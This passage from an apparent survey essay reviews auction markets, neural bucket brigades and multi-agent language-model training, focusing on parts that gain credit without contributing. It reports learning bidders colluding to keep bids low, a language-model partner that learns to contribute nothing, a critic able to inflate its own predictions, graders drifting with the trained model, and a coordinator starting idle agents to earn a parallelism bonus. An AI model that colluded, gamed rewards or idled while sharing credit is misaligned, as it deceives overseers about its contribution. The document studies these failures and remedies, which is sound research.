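Exact copies make a poor model of an open market. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that a winner whose copy bids the same amount pays what the position is worth and earns nothing. No company would enter such a market or copy its own agent. A programmer who owns all the agents can ignore this objection unless the agents also pay a tax, as in Hayek3. With a tax, agents that consistently made zero profit before tax would go bankrupt.

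The results are worse when agents have no competition. Gemp and colleagues built a market of translators in which each agent pays a cost to translate between one pair of languages and a finished translation earns $1. With one agent per pair, a half-finished translation often had only one possible buyer. That buyer bid almost nothing under the first-price rule and paid nothing under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule. Earlier translators couldn't cover their costs and went bankrupt, which left even fewer buyers, until the market failed. Under the plain Vickrey rule, sellers were still paid, but only through subsidies, which reached $0.88 on a single sale.

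Competition between similar agents with somewhat different costs was enough to fix this. Two of the four methods for learning first-price bids kept the market going with two agents per pair, and all four did with four agents per pair.

Gemp and colleagues then used language models as agents. In one test, eight agents searched four separate collections of documents and a ninth wrote the answer. The market answered 73.4 per cent of questions correctly, against 48.4 per cent for a single agent using the same small model. A single agent with a larger model scored 78.8 per cent at about ten times the cost. The market's gain over the single small-model agent can't be credited to the auction alone, because another language model first rated how relevant each agent was to the question. On a different set of questions, the market and the single small-model agent both scored about 85 per cent.

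How the agents learned to bid mattered more than the equilibrium theory would suggest. The 73.4 per cent came from a method in which agents bid a smaller fraction of the estimated value after a win and a larger one after a loss. With PPO, the same market scored only 40 per cent. PPO compared each profit with a running average of earlier profits. As competition reduced profits, even profitable sales fell below that average, so PPO lowered the bids when they needed to rise.

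How much can shading cost once bidding has settled? Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, start from a known result that a first-price auction keeps at least 63 per cent of the best achievable value in equilibrium, or 86.5 per cent if the bidders' values are independent. They show that close rivals raise this minimum. If at least two bidders always value the task at a fraction α or more of the expected best value, the minimum is

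(1 − 1/e) + α/e

The guarantee is 82 per cent with α = 0.5 and 96 per cent with α = 0.9. It weakens quickly if rivals are sometimes missing. When two bidders reach the 0.9 level only nine times in ten, it falls back to 63 per cent, though with 16 such bidders it is 84 per cent. These figures apply to the sale of a single task, so they don't limit the losses that could build up over a chain of sales.

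### Bidders that learn to collude

Having several bidders doesn't guarantee competition. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) let two simple Q-learning programs bid against each other for an item worth 1 to both. They ran the experiment 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. Bids rose to the competitive level, just below 1, in second-price auctions but averaged 0.24 in first-price auctions.

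Nobody had programmed the bidders to cooperate, and they kept no record of each other's behaviour. The winner of a first-price auction gains by lowering its bid until it only just beats its rival's, so both programs moved back towards low bids after each spell of experimenting. When Banchio and Skrzypacz told each bidder the lowest bid that would have won, the bidding became competitive again. Adding a third bidder raised the bids but did not end the collusion.

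In a chain of agents, low bids would also distort earlier decisions. Suppose two agents can each make the last move to a reward of 100, and both settle on bids of about 24. The agent that brings the robot to them earns only 24, so an agent that leads to a room worth 60 outbids it. The colluding agents are parasites by the definition used here, because they increase their own profit by underpaying the agent before them, and the system ends up with 60 instead of 100.

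The case for second-price auctions on these grounds is not settled. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) warns that the contrast between the two formats came entirely from Q-learning and may not hold for other algorithms. Truthful auctions can also fail if the bidders share a goal. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two simulated refineries bid for pollution permits under a generalised second-price rule. When training rewarded their joint profit, they learned to collude without communicating, just from seeing each other's permit holdings.

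Copies that look beyond the current sale have a strong incentive to collude. If a position is worth 100 to each of two copies, truthful bidding earns both nothing. If they take turns bidding 100 and 0, the winner of each sale pays 0 and gains 100. The copy bidding 0 can't gain in that sale by bidding more, since it would have to pay 100 to win. Chang's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that agents care only about the current sale.

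Even without collusion, bidders may not learn to bid truthfully. A bidder that keeps losing a second-price auction earns 0 from every losing bid, so its payoffs give it no reason to move its bid towards its true value. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (2024) proves that mixing in another kind of truthful auction can correct this. A common class of learning algorithms then bids truthfully with high probability after enough rounds. This would be harder in a chain, because the value of winning changes whenever later agents change their bids.

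### Hypotheses that pay for their promises

A truthful bid is wrong whenever the bidder's estimate is wrong. If Y mistakenly values a dead end at 120, its copy does too, and X still gets 120 for leading the robot there. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, start from agents whose estimates may be wrong and ask what a learner should do with them. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, place this theory in the same line of work as Holland's and Baum's systems.

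The learner faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It draws on a collection of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call the learner a bounded rational inductive agent if it meets two requirements:

1. No overestimation: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
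2. Coverage: if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner's own estimate, the learner must have tested it by following its advice. Over those tests, the running total of reward minus promise must fall without limit.

The first requirement alone would allow a learner to always estimate 0 and choose badly. Coverage prevents this, because such a learner would violate it if any hypothesis reliably delivered more than 0.

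An auction can meet both requirements. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises but, as in Hayek3, can't bid more than its wealth. The winner makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward, and the learner uses the winning bid as its estimate. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The allowances shrink towards zero, but the total each hypothesis receives from them grows without limit.

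Suppose one hypothesis always promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5, while a rival promises and delivers 0.6. If the first has saved 2 points, it wins four times and its wealth falls to 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and then 0.5. It can now bid only 0.5, so the rival takes over. The allowance eventually lets it bid more than 0.6 and win another test, which it fails. For hypothesis number 1, saving enough for the next test takes about 105 rounds near round 1,000 and about 105,000 rounds near round 1,000,000. The learner never stops testing it, but the tests become so rare that the average reward lost to them approaches zero.

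The same accounting limits overestimation. A hypothesis that has won an auction can't have negative wealth, so together such hypotheses can't have overpaid by more than the total allowance. With the formula above, that limit is less than 24 points in the first million rounds.

These allowances come from outside the economy, like the money that ruined cooperation in some of Baum's runs. They do less harm here because they shrink and because hypotheses pay their bids to the auctioneer. A hypothesis therefore can't survive by selling worthless positions to others that have just received money. Qi and colleagues also guarantee each new agent a test by setting its bid slightly above its rivals' the first time it can act, but they don't promise further tests to an agent that fails and goes bankrupt.

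The theory also covers questions that the learner can't work out in time. Suppose it can choose between a known sum and a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of π, either 0 or 1. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to value the bet at one half and to take the known sum whenever that is more than one half. The learner needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it evaluates. Otherwise a hypothesis could predict the learner's choice and forecast a reward of 1 for some other option, and the learner would never test that forecast.

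The guarantees hold only in the long run and cover only the immediate reward from each decision. Hypotheses don't pay one another, so one whose advice earns nothing now but makes a later reward possible would run out of money. The theory also avoids the false prices that can arise in a chain of sales, because it has no such chain.

It also does not rule out collusion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two such learners playing a game against each other can settle arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. These outcomes include lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In an auction, they include two bidders keeping their bids low and sharing the profit.

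## Competition for reward inside neural networks and teams of language models

Researchers designed the auction systems as markets, whereas a neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. In Schmidhuber's neural bucket brigade of 1989, these weights also serve as money.

### Connection weight as money

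Schmidhuber divided the units into small groups. At each time step, only the unit with the largest total input in each group switches on. A connection from an active unit adds its weight to the receiving unit's total, so the weight works much like a bid.

A connection that helps to switch on a unit gives up a fraction λ of its weight. That weight goes to the connections that switched on its sender one step earlier, in proportion to how much each contributed. If the network does something useful, an outside critic adds a fraction η to the weights that led to the active output. For a connection that has just contributed:

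new weight = old weight − λ × old weight + share of later payments + η × old weight (if rewarded)

Apart from these rewards, the total changes only through a leak at the input units, which have no incoming connections to receive a payment.

Suppose two connections with weights of 3 and 1 switch on unit H, which then switches on an output unit through a connection of weight 2. With Schmidhuber's λ of 0.005, the last connection gives up 0.01 in weight, and the first two receive 0.0075 and 0.0025. The smaller one gets its quarter even if H would have won without it, so a connection can gain weight by being active at the right time, as Holland's free riders did.

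Schmidhuber tried the method on small tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Report whether exactly one of two inputs is on | Solved after about 155 presentations of each pattern; about 674 for a solution that lasted |
| Reproduce eight patterns through three groups of two units | Solved after about 1,364 presentations of each pattern, but never lastingly |
| The same with four groups | A lasting solution after about 2,460 presentations |
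| Tell leftward from rightward motion | A lasting solution in 9 of 10 runs |

Early solutions often broke down with further training. Schmidhuber traced this to the units that lose a competition, because their weights don't change. A unit may lose only narrowly on pattern A. If it then gains a little weight on pattern B, it can win on A as well, where it is wrong. Similarly, the hoarding rule R took money from the kitchen into the hall.

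These results show that the payments can train a small network. Schmidhuber did not prove that they must work and left open whether the method could handle difficult control tasks.

### A network's calculation as a market

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh start with a "deep market", in which agents take turns buying the whole state of the world, as in Hayek. To turn an ordinary neural network into such a market, they let the state be the list of numbers that one layer of units passes to the next. Each agent holds the weights for one layer. It buys the list, applies its weights and sells the result. If only the agents with the network's own weights have money, the market performs the same calculation as the network.

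The construction gives money to the right agents by hand, so it doesn't show that trading would select them. Each agent is also a whole layer, so the units within a layer don't compete.

Developers normally train a neural network by gradient descent. Backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate how a slight change in each weight would affect it, and the program then adjusts every weight a little to reduce the error. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's training loop, which they call "Capitalism", the weights inside an agent never change. Training only moves money between agents, so the market can improve only if it already contains a better agent or somebody adds one. They acknowledge that listing huge numbers of agents is inefficient compared with following a gradient.

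Prices and gradients are closely connected. In a "wide market", agents trade separate goods instead of the whole world. If a miller can turn one more sack of grain into two bags of flour that sell for 3 each and a bag of bran that sells for 0.5, the extra sack is worth 6.5 to the miller. The farmer can use that price to work out what more seed is worth, and so on back through the economy. Backpropagation does the same calculation, with the effect on the final error in place of the price.

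A later essay by one of the two, *price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, shows that if each firm in a chain adjusts its own production to raise its profit at these prices, the adjustments are identical to gradient descent. This removes the difference in training rules, but only by also removing the agents' money. The firms have no savings, so a firm can't use past earnings to outbid a better one or survive on money that belongs to another. The essay leaves wealth and budgets as an open question.

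### Three conditions for parasitic parts

The older systems had three features that together let parasitic rules grow:

1. Each part had its own store of credit.
2. A part's pay could differ from its contribution.
3. Credit decided which parts survived or had influence.

The neural bucket brigade has all three, although it never deletes or copies a connection. Ordinary gradient training on examples with known answers lacks most of them.

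A unit in an ordinary neural network cannot save up reward and spend it to win a turn. The program calculates the gradient, uses it to correct the weights and discards it. Some methods keep a running average of each weight's past gradients to set the size of the next correction, but units cannot spend this either. The weights last, and a large weight may reflect success on old examples. But if it causes an error on a new example, the next correction acts on it directly, along with every other weight that affected the result.

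Credit also follows contribution more closely. A unit is not strengthened if its output does not affect the error. The free rider P was active whenever the useful rule C was, and took half of C's 100 points. In a network, P and C could be two units that are always on together, and the network would add their weights to predict a reward of 100. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises each to 50. This is the same split as in Holland's system, but the prediction is still 100, so P does not lead the robot to choose the worse room.

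The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, though. If a result depends on the product of two weights and both are zero, neither gets any correction, even if raising both would help. This can stop a network from learning something, but it doesn't reward a parasite. Hayek had the same difficulty learning two new moves that were useful only together.

The third condition holds only weakly. Weights determine how much influence a unit has, but having influence doesn't let it gain more, and ordinary training doesn't replace weak units with copies of strong ones.

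### When one learned part grades another

Abram Demski, a co-author of the theory of bounded inductive rationality, argues both against and for the analogy in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. He calls backpropagation "essentially the correct version of what bucket-brigade was overtly trying to do". Both pass credit back along a chain, but backpropagation calculates each part's credit from the performance of the whole. This is a strong reason to think that Holland's parasites won't reappear in a network that learns from known answers.

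Learning to act is harder because the program is never shown what reward another action would have brought. Policy-gradient methods deal with this by crediting every action that came before a reward. Suppose an attempt takes ten steps and only the third one matters. After a success, all ten become more likely. The other nine will occur just as often in failures, so their undeserved credit should cancel out over many attempts. In Holland's system, P received its half every time, so its undeserved credit did not cancel out.

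Many systems reduce this noise with a critic, a second learned part that predicts how much reward is still to come. An action gets credit if the prediction rises after it. Demski argues that the critic must learn from accuracy alone. If rewards also shape its predictions, parasites could enter the system, as they did with the bucket brigade. He describes this part of his argument as speculative.

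If the critic itself earned a reward whenever it predicted success, it could raise every prediction from 50 to 100 and collect more reward, although nothing in the world had improved. EURISKO's H59 raised its own Worth in much the same way. Keeping the critic separate prevents this, but it also prevents the system from learning which predictions are worth making. Miller and Drexler objected to Lenat's protected code for a similar reason.

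Language models now often grade other language models, which makes parasitism a more practical concern. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* warns that if the grader comes from the same model family as the model in training, the two can drift together until the grades carry no information. This grader failure counts as parasitism in the sense used here only if some part of the system gains influence from the bad grades.

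### Lazy partners

The second condition recurs more plainly in teams of language models. Developers often train these teams by giving every member the same reward for the team's final answer, so a member that did nothing gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this in ReMA, a method in which two agents take turns working on each mathematics problem. One plans and checks, and the other carries out the steps. They are trained with GRPO, a procedure that makes several attempts at each problem, then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Every turn in an attempt gets the same credit.

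After training, the second agent often returned a blank or repeated the plan. To measure its influence, Zhang and colleagues hid each of its messages from the model and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. The second agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero. Accuracy on 500 problems fell from 75.0 per cent to 74.4 per cent after training. That is a difference of only three problems, so the loss of influence is the better evidence.

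The two agents are one model with two sets of instructions, so the lazy agent has no account of its own and doesn't grow at its partner's expense. The model learned that it could do nothing in one of its two roles.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to an averaging step in the training formula, which divides each turn's credit by the number of turns. If a two-turn attempt and a six-turn attempt both succeed, each turn in the short one gets three times as much credit. Empty replies tend to occur in short conversations, so training reinforces them more. Zhang and colleagues also say that the formula penalises short failures less, but it actually gives each turn in a short failure a larger penalty. Their explanation therefore works only for successful attempts.

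Their remedy removes the averaging and rewards each message partly for its influence on the next one. It also rewards the second agent for discarding its earlier work and starting again when that helps.

| Method (7-billion-parameter model) | Average score on seven mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Two agents, no training | 50.2 |
| Two agents, shared reward (ReMA) | 52.0 |
| One agent trained alone | 55.1 |
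| Two agents with the remedy | 58.4 |

The reward for influence seems to account for most of the improvement. On a test of olympiad problems, the full method scored 52.3 per cent, against 42.6 for ReMA. A version that removed the averaging but did not reward influence scored only 45.3. But a misleading message also influences the next one, so rewarding influence is safe only alongside a reward for the right answer.

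Rewarding a group doesn't guarantee that its members will contribute. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested a model trained on collective rewards in a game where each agent chooses how much of its endowment to contribute. Average contributions reached 81 per cent after 100 training steps, then fell to 31 per cent by step 150. When agents could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent. In their written reasoning, the agents mentioned the safety of a guaranteed payoff more often, but they did not become more openly selfish. In a fishing game resembling Hardin's commons, the same model requested roughly the sustainable catch throughout, and the stock never collapsed.

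Rewards for activity can also encourage useless work. The survey of orchestration traces describes "pseudo-parallelism", in which a coordinating model that gets a bonus for working in parallel starts extra agents that do nothing useful. If the bonus were 0.1 per extra agent, starting ten idle agents would earn the model as much as solving a task with a reward of 1.

### Paying each model for what it adds

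The most direct remedy is to compare the team's result with what it would have been without a given member. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, did this with a Thinker that writes out some reasoning and a Solver that gives the answer. They ran the Solver alone on the same problem and credited the Thinker with the difference between the team's result and the Solver's. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets nothing, so the test that defines a parasitic rule also determines the reward.

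The gains were small and uneven. With GRPO, all four models scored 1 to 2.2 points higher in accuracy on the 500-problem set than they did with a shared reward. On a set of 40 competition problems, one model improved from 42.5 to 52.5 per cent, while another dropped from 57.5 to 45. The method also uses extra computation for the Solver's separate attempts, which the comparison doesn't account for.

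If credit is measured by removing members one at a time, two members that do the same useful work both get none, just as identical rules do. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging what a member adds over every order in which the team could have formed. If two members find the same fact, worth 1 point, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets half a point. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) argues that duplicated work would earn almost nothing under this rule, but in a team of two a copy earns half the credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) also bases its training rewards on Shapley values.

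The clearest comparison of payment rules comes from He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*. They had teams of a small model search software documentation for 20 planted contradictions and hand in a combined list. In one example, the score adds a quarter of a point for each correct claim and subtracts a sixteenth for each wrong one:

| Member's claims | Paid for own success | Paid the team's score | Paid by Shapley value |
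|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| One correct (already in the first member's list), one wrong | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Three wrong | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |

Under the team's score, the third member earns as much as the first, although the team would have done better without it.

He and colleagues then trained the model for 40 steps under each rule, using a score that combines accuracy with the number of contradictions found. These are the results for new documents with teams of four:

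| Payment rule | Claims that were correct | Contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 6.2% |
| Own success | 12.2% | 5.5% |
| Team's score | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Shapley value | 58.4% | 9.2% |

Agents trained on their own success more than doubled their individual scores, but their teams did worse than untrained teams. In a related run that rewarded agents only for finding contradictions and did not penalize errors, claims rose from 0.8 to 36 per run and the share that was correct fell from 34 to 5 per cent.

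Free riding does not account for all the bad claims made under the team's score. He and colleagues prove that, with the combined score, an extra claim is worth making if its chance of being correct is more than half the current score. The untrained team scored about 10 per cent, so even a claim with a 6 per cent chance of being correct was worth making. The team's combined score rose from 10.5 to 10.9 per cent under the shared reward.

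The Shapley rule's advantage was also smaller in larger teams. With eight members, the combined score was 20.1 per cent, against 19.5 without training. The rule also leaves an incentive to copy, although He and colleagues suggest that it removes it. A member that copies another's finding still gets half its value. Their system passes half of each positive share to any members whose messages the claim cites, but a copier that cites its source keeps a quarter of the finding's value.

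### Markets of language models

The Hayek-style economy of Qi and colleagues meets all three conditions, but its underlying model never changes, so competition affects only the agents' instructions, bids and wealth.

On mathematics problems, an economy of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9 to 57 per cent in its best run. A single agent without that limit scored 51.9 per cent, which was higher than the economy's average run. To test whether one agent would take over, Qi and colleagues added a generalist with every tool to an economy of specialists working on financial questions. The generalist multiplied briefly, but soon only one copy was left, while the specialists continued to spread.

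They prove that surviving bids should end up close to what acting is worth, provided that good new agents keep arriving and the income from each situation follows a stable pattern. That pattern can shift whenever other agents enter or leave. Bankruptcy also works less well against groups, because payments within a group cancel out. Qi and colleagues therefore conclude that a cartel can survive as long as it doesn't lose money overall to the rest of the economy.

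Suppose an idle agent buys a position for 90. Its partner, which acts only after the idle agent has, buys the position for 95 and earns 100. Each makes 5 points, so neither goes bankrupt, although the idle agent did nothing except trigger its partner. The pair lasts until a new agent makes the partner's move without waiting for the idle agent and outbids it.

The economy's fixed bids also worked better than bids set by the language model itself. A likely difficulty, which *MarketBench* (2026) points to, is that bidding sensibly for a task requires a model to judge its own costs and chance of success, a different skill from doing the task.
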